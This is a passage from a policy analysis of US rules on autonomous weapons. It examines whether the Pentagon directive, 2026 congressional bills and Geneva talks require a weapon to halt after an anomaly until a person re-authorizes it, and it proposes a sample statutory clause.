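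The waiver doesn't cover the general policy either, so a weapon that reaches troops this way must still terminate the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. But none of the senior officials will have checked its design for this. It would be sensible for any waiver to require a test of the halt, kept short because the weapon is needed quickly, and to set an expiry date after which the weapon needs the full review.

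### What the directive means by failure

The directive repeatedly calls for minimizing the probability and consequences of failure. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," not as achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets."

A program manager could use this passage to argue against a sensitive trigger. The principle is reasonable, because a weapon that never fires is useless, but it rules out fewer triggers than a manager might want. Even if an operator refused every request, the ten aircraft would lose only 5 percent of ordinary observations, so they could still engage targets.

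The passage also doesn't specify who decides what level is acceptable. Under a re-authorization requirement, someone has to choose a number, such as how many of the ten anomalies may continue, and take formal responsibility for it.

The same definition counts both actual and "perceived" losses of function as failures. A false alarm from a health monitor could qualify, so a program would have a reason to log needless halts along with real faults.

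### What a specification has to add

The directive doesn't list triggers, set a minimum rank for the person who answers, set a minimum time for the decision, or require anyone to publish how often weapons halt. It has to cover everything from ship guns to loitering aircraft, so a rule like "halt after 60 seconds without contact" would fit poorly there. So would a minimum decision time, because a 20-second wait is easy for an aircraft that can circle but impossible for a gun facing a fast missile.

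The directive's failure to specify the operator's rank is harder to excuse. An operator is anyone who operates the weapon, so the most junior person at the console may be able to lift a halt triggered by a possible ambulance. A department-wide rule could at least require each program to name who may lift the halt for each type of triggering event.

Both editions of the directive require displays to be easy for trained operators to understand. The 2023 edition adds the example of a display that shows which actions the operator has to perform and which ones the system will perform. A display like that might have helped the Patriot crews in 2003.

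A drafter can also use the directive's testing rules, which call for additional tests of each new or revised "operating state," as directed by DOT&E. The rules also mention a "state transition matrix," which describes how a system can move from one state to another. A specification could define "halted" as a state that the aircraft enters automatically and leaves for "searching" or "attacking" only after an operator's command. If a software update later allowed the aircraft to leave that state by itself, the matrix would change, and under the directive the whole system might need to be tested again. DOT&E, which has lost much of its staff, would have to order the tests.

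The policy does not apply to every system involved in an attack. It excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed platforms, for instance, and software that only recommends targets to people is not usually a weapon system. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a weapon can attack the school on time, inside its area and with every sensor working. CSIS notes that treating the whole "kill chain," from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system would require a new definition. Such a definition would make it easier to require re-authorization triggers for errors that start outside the weapon.

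### Critics, defenders and the missing record

Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 edition a missed opportunity. It credits the Pentagon with adding design constraints and review requirements, but objects that the new text keeps the waiver, which it regards as a significant loophole, and leaves key terms ambiguous. The ambiguity is the more serious problem for re-authorization, because the clause's open wording affects all the weapons rather than only one that receives a waiver.

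Defenders reply that the Pentagon meant to make an existing process work. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon's announcement, stresses what stayed the same, including the requirement that people who authorize or operate these weapons use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new edition "doesn't change the approval requirements" and that senior officials still make the decision. A new working group gathers the information those officials need and advises program staff who are unsure whether a weapon requires review.

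According to advocates and experts cited in a later Breaking Defense article (2023), the working group and a new flow chart turned a vague process into one that program staff can follow, without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. Lawfare, a national security publication, reports that many people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believed the directive banned some weapons. If program managers avoided autonomous designs because of that belief, a clearer process may lead to more autonomous weapons. It would also be better than having developers guess, because officials would check more of these weapons for the terminate-or-ask clause.

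Very little evidence shows how the process has worked. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2019 Pentagon statement that, "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." A Congressional Research Service report that year likewise reported no known case of a weapon going through it, and Lawfare later found no evidence that this had changed. So it seems that no senior official used the one checklist that includes the clause for nearly seven years. Perhaps the services built only exempt weapons or described weapons in ways that avoided the review, but the public record does not show which.

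The Pentagon has disclosed little about its reviews of autonomous weapons. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop still described the department as largely unforthcoming. It apparently has not published how many weapons it has approved, refused or given waivers. It is reasonable to keep secret which events trigger re-authorization of a particular weapon, because an enemy could exploit them. Annual totals of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less, and would at least show whether the department was using the review process.

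Deputy secretaries of defense signed both editions of the directive, and the same office grants the waivers. A new edition could change "obtain" back to "seek," or drop the clause, without a vote in Congress.

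## Writing the requirement into law

A statute would make the halt harder to remove. Three bills from 2026 would put rules for autonomous weapons into law. None would clearly require a weapon to stop after an anomaly and stay stopped until a person lets it continue, though each contains something such a law would need.

### The Coons-Reed bill

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed borrowed much of the directive for the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill. Before a weapon enters prototyping or formal development, a Pentagon official would have to verify one of two things:

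- The weapon "is designed to complete engagements" within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the commander's intentions.
- "If not designed" that way, the weapon will terminate engagements or obtain more operator input before continuing.

The directive's duty applies whenever a weapon is *unable* to stay within its limits, which can happen to any weapon, but the bill's version applies only to weapons not designed to stay within limits. The ten aircraft in the invented case would pass on the first condition because their designers built them to stay inside a 10 km by 10 km box for an hour, so the official would not have to check what an aircraft does when its satellite receiver fails and it drifts out of the box.

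The second condition barely works by itself, because a weapon with no limits in its design has nothing to trigger a halt unless it requests human approval before every engagement. The sponsors may not have intended any of this. A short edit would fix it by joining the two conditions with "and" and beginning the second with "if unable to do so in operation."

The bill also requires that operators keep a way to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior." An off switch only helps if somebody notices the behavior. The bill requires personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons, but one person watching ten aircraft would miss a lot.

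The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering alone would conduct both the early review and the review before fielding, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the second. The directive, by contrast, requires three officials for each review. As in the directive, the list for the review before fielding omits the terminate-or-ask rule.

Each verification would last three years. This improves on the directive, under which approvals never expire and only a substantial change requires a new one. But three years is a long time for software. A developer who retrains the targeting model every month would produce 36 versions in that time, and the bill treats a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too. The bill does require testing after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work, but it does not specify whether commanders must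 stop using a weapon whose verification has expired.

The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment," which are really levels of risk. Level 2 covers weapons whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk to life or safety. No other rule for weapons in the bill depends on the level. A drafter could use the levels by requiring re-authorization of every Level 2 weapon after an anomaly.

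### Ten exemptions

Under the directive, a ship's gun is exempt from the senior review but must still end the engagement or get operator input when it cannot keep to its limits. The Coons-Reed bill would exempt ten categories of system from its general policy, deactivation requirement and reviews. The testing rules would not apply to them either, because those rules cover only systems subject to the general policy. The bill's prohibitions would still apply, including one on using lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment.

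Some exemptions are uncontroversial, such as those for unguided munitions and unarmed platforms. Others cover supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, and supervised weapons that defend drones. The exemption for intercepting attacks omits the directive's restriction to local defense of bases and crewed platforms, so it could cover a supervised weapon defending almost anything.

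The tenth category is the most worrying for re-authorization. It covers any weapon that no operator continuously monitors, provided that the Secretary of Defense has reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary must also notify Congress, and the exemption applies only if no defense committee objects within 30 days. A very accurate weapon could well qualify, but unmonitored weapons most need to halt by themselves because nobody is there to notice a problem. The committees' power to object may not survive either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot keep this kind of veto over executive decisions.

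### The Kelly bill

Another U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, comes closer to listing triggers. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced it on June 4. It would require weapons to have "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when they are "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack."

Manual control is the wrong fallback for at least one of those events, because an operator usually takes control through a communications link, which an enemy can jam. The bill also lets the weapon keep attacking until somebody takes manual control. A requirement to lock the weapon first, then offer manual control if the link allows it, would cover all four events.

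Two qualifiers, "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design," weaken the rule further. The second lets a manufacturer avoid the duty by designing a weapon without manual control. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a missile seconds from impact can't be flown by hand. A better text would still require a fallback but let its form vary with the design.

The bill is stronger on evidence. Weapons would have to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions well enough for a later review. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the Pentagon fields it. An independent team would attack the weapon with jamming, false signals and broken communications, and testers would repeat their tests after any significant software update or change of environment.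 Retesting after such changes is better than retesting on a fixed three-year schedule, though it would give DOT&E a lot of work after its staff cuts.

### The incident repository

The Kelly bill would also create a central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, including cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed." The repository would include, for example, an incident in which an aircraft halted before attacking a vehicle beside an ambulance. Without such a rule, the military would learn mainly from attacks that went wrong, which are rarer than near misses, and only after people had been harmed.

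The number of halts could make reporting difficult. Ten aircraft that halt 59 times an hour would generate 5,900 halts in 100 missions, and about five in six would be false alarms. The bill does not make clear whether a false alarm counts as "anomalous" behavior. It would be sensible for software to log every halt automatically and for people to write reports only on the genuine anomalies and a sample of the rest.

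Kelly wants the Pentagon to model the repository on aviation safety reporting. The best-known American system works partly because NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator, and because pilots who report their own honest mistakes usually avoid penalties. The bill would let operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability or its screens without fear of reprisal. That protection should clearly cover operators who report approving a bad request, because nobody else may know it happened. The bill leaves the repository inside the Pentagon and requires only classified briefings to Congress, so outsiders might learn little from it.

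### The Beyer bill

In July, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating each use of force. It would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of an autonomous weapon.

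The word "or" lets either approval or oversight satisfy the requirement. Approval means that the weapon waits for a person, while oversight can mean that a person watches and may object. The requirement covers the "decision to use" a weapon, which might mean only the decision to launch it. The commander in the invented case could therefore comply by approving the mission and assigning an operator to watch, without requiring the weapon to halt after an anomaly.

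Another, much stricter provision would require a commander or operator, for the first five years, to verify "any target" with a second source or with data that did not come exclusively from AI. The bill does not specify whether this means checking each vehicle before the attack or a class of target before launch. If each vehicle had to be checked, the ten aircraft could no longer choose targets for themselves, and an operator would again have 3.6 seconds per observation. Checking only a class of target would add little. Requiring a separate source is still sound, and a re-authorization rule could require it only for halted weapons, which would take far fewer checks.

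Beyer exempts missile defense and other systems that engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" in use against the United States or its forces. This is narrower than an exemption for all defensive systems, but it could still cover systems that attack tanks or rocket launchers, since those are also weapons. The text should therefore refer to weapons in flight.

Within a year, the Pentagon would have to report how far the rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. That is useful, but the report should also state how many of the prevented attacks would have been mistakes. The careful operator described earlier refuses about 7.6 genuine anomalies and five false alarms in the hour. The report would show nearly 13 prevented attacks, and a reader could not tell that the operator had been right about most of them.

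The table compares the three bills on the points that matter for re-authorization.

| | Coons-Reed | Beyer | Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What makes the weapon halt | A design without limits | Nothing specific | Nothing, but operators need a way to take manual control |
| If nobody answers | No attack, where the rule applies | Depends on whether the Pentagon chooses approval or oversight | Not covered |
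| What the Pentagon must record or report | An annual report on how it applies the law | One report on force prevented or delayed | Target data, operators' actions, incidents and near misses |
| When a weapon needs a new check | After three years, with tests after changes | Not covered | After a significant software update or change of environment |
| Defense against incoming missiles | Exempt, if operators supervise | Exempt | Still allowed, if people supervise |

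A fourth proposal, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff, concerns design and safety requirements and extends to semi-autonomous weapons.

### The defense authorization act

The requirement is most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual military policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version for fiscal 2027 largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association. It also seems to draw on Kelly's bill. A passage the association quotes, about enabling commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility, matches Kelly's wording. Like Kelly's bill, the committee's version includes an incident repository, which the Coons-Reed bill lacks.

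The advocacy group ARI welcomed the Senate draft as a set of "initial steps." Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, written for the group, says the House draft failed to adopt stronger requirements for human control. The House draft would instead make the Pentagon update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* also reports. An order to update a policy does not guarantee a halt, since the update could remove one.

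Disputes over other subjects then delayed both versions. In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate bill over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The vote to begin considering it was 50 to 46 in favor, short of the 60 votes required. The House passed its version by four votes on July 22, after adopting a rule that would attach a disputed voter identification bill. POGO noted in September that negotiators could still reconcile the House bill with the Senate committee's text, even if the full Senate never debated that text.

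On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began moving a shell bill that could be used to pass the defense act and a stopgap funding law together. Thune said the act was far enough along to pass if it could be attached to another bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). House leaders reportedly preferred to pass the funding separately, and on December 7 the two chambers still had not agreed on a plan (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*).

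None of this was law in early December. The wording of the halt is the first thing to check in the final act, because if negotiators kept "if not designed," the act would resemble the directive's rule without having its effect. Any separate bills that Congress does not pass will expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Negotiations in Geneva

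Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules. They still have to negotiate what the rules will contain and whether to make them legally binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

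The negotiators can build on existing text. In a 2023 report adopted by consensus, the convention's group of government experts concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The group's later draft text also covers human intervention and deactivation, as part of what it calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control."

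A re-authorization rule needs more than limits and a way to deactivate the weapon. A weapon with a time limit and an off switch could still attack after its cameras failed, as long as the time limit had not expired and nobody had pressed the switch. Negotiators could connect the two with one sentence requiring a weapon that leaves its limits, or cannot determine whether it is within them, to stop attacking until a person decides that it may continue. The term "context-appropriate" would not create that duty by itself, because each government can decide what its own context requires.

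The US directive seems to come closest to a national rule of this kind. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that humans can suspend at any time. A US-led political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither document requires a weapon to stop by itself and wait for new approval. No government appears to have published a general requirement for new approval after unexpected events, though some may have one in classified rules of engagement.

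### A sample clause

The clause below is a suggestion for a US statute. A national policy or a treaty could use most of it with different officials.

1. Before activating an autonomous weapon system, a commander shall approve a written list of measurable conditions under which it may attack. The list shall cover time, area, target type, number of attacks, protected people and objects, and system health. It shall also state what the system does if it loses contact.
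2. If a listed condition no longer holds, if the system cannot confirm that it holds, or if an operator orders a halt, the system shall stop attacking, lock its weapons and begin the fallback that the list gives for that event.
3. The weapons shall stay locked until a person whom the commander has named for that event decides that the system may continue, after seeing current information about why it halted. No answer, or a late answer, is a refusal. The list may let the system unlock itself only after it has turned back inside its permitted area.
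4. Nobody may use paragraph 3 to approve a use beyond the conditions for which the Department approved the system.
5. The system shall preserve its sensor data, its software version, the reason for the halt and the person's answer. Each year, the Secretary shall report to Congress the number of halts, approvals and refusals, and how many approvals and refusals later proved wrong.
6. Paragraphs 2 and 3 do not apply while the system is defending people or property against a missile, shell, rocket or attack drone in flight. This exemption ends at once for a system whose operator receives a report of friendly fire.
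7. The Secretary shall set detection thresholds and time limits by regulation, and review them every year.

Paragraph 1 lists subjects instead of numbers because a limit such as "two strikes" may suit an aircraft but make no sense for a ship. It also makes a named person responsible for the list, including the parts that engineers write. The sentence on lost contact lets the commander either halt a jammed weapon or approve limited attacks in advance. The jammed weapon must still obey every other condition, so it has to stop if it also detects an ambulance.

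"Cannot confirm" in paragraph 2 covers an aircraft that can no longer determine whether it is inside the box, a case the directive only arguably covers. Read strictly, the phrase would halt every aircraft all the time, because no sensor can prove that no ambulance is nearby. Paragraph 7 therefore has to turn it into thresholds, such as a required detection rate at a given distance. The same paragraph requires the weapon to "stop attacking," not just to end one engagement and move on to the next.

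Paragraph 3 requires a decision "that the system may continue," which is narrower than the directive's "additional operator input." The person named for that event must make the decision, so a commander can let any operator clear a navigation fault but reserve the decision about a possible ambulance for someone more senior. The word "current" is meant to prevent approval based on an image several minutes old. The exception for area limits avoids sending the operator a request when there is nothing left to judge.

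Paragraph 4 stops an operator from approving a weapon for use in a town if it was originally approved only for the desert. The operator may not know what the original approval covered, so the control station should block the request.

The yearly report in paragraph 5 counts errors in both directions, unlike Beyer's. It is also Congress's main way to enforce the requirement, since American courts rarely review how the military uses its weapons. Department-wide totals would be enough for this, and an enemy could not learn from them what halts a particular weapon.

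The exemption in paragraph 6 depends on the target, because almost any weapon can count as defensive. Its serious weakness is that it would still have applied to the F/A-18s that the USS Gettysburg fired at and the Tornado over Kuwait, because they looked like missiles to the crews. Ending the exemption when friendly fire is reported might have helped prevent the Gettysburg's second shot, but not its first. During the resulting lock, the crew could still fire each shot themselves, which matters if real missiles are on the way. Stronger protection against friendly fire would mean a greater risk to the ship.

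The clause leaves out ARI's five-second minimum because the right time depends on the question and the weapon, and so belongs in the regulations. The clause also has no general waiver. If Congress insisted on one, the waiver should expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, and require a basic test of the halt first.

### "A statute is too slow to change"

One objection to a statute is that detectors and tactics change every few months, while a mistake in the law can last for years. Congress normally has a chance to amend military law every year, but in 2026 unrelated disputes over Iran and voter identification held up the autonomous weapons provisions of the 2027 defense act.

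Statutes are slow to amend, so the best approach is to keep technical details out of this one. The sample clause sets no detection thresholds and names no type of sensor or software. The Secretary could adjust the thresholds within weeks. The statute keeps the halt, the human decision and the rule about silence, none of which depends on how a particular detector works. Those parts should be slow to change, because otherwise a deputy secretary could drop them in the middle of a war without telling anyone.

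Under this division, a Secretary who disliked the law could set thresholds so high that the weapons almost never halted. The yearly report would help to expose this. If ten aircraft flew for 100 hours and halted only twice, their detector would be either extremely good or barely functional. Congress could also require the Secretary to publish the maximum rate of missed anomalies, without revealing what the detectors are designed to detect.

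### "A rival may not follow"

A law in one country does not bind its enemies, and a treaty might not help much because the halt is mostly software inside the weapon. Inspectors would struggle to confirm that a foreign weapon has it, and a military could switch it off with an update after the inspectors left. Drafters should therefore assume that some opponents will have no such rule.

For loitering aircraft, the halt is probably worth having anyway. In the invented case, the group would lose about 16 of its 990 ordinary observations to delays and needless refusals, but an operator would stop most attacks on targets the commander never meant to approve. Some of those targets may be on the commander's own side, as in the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, and preventing friendly-fire deaths benefits a country whatever its rivals do. The exemption for incoming weapons removes the case in which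 waiting would do the most harm.

The objection is strongest under heavy jamming. If American aircraft halt whenever an anomaly coincides with a lost link, and the enemy's aircraft keep attacking, the enemy gains an advantage that grows with the jamming. Commanders can reduce this advantage by approving limited attacks in advance and using short-range links that are harder to jam, but they can't remove it. A legislature that passes the clause accepts some lost engagements in such a war, and the yearly report should include them.
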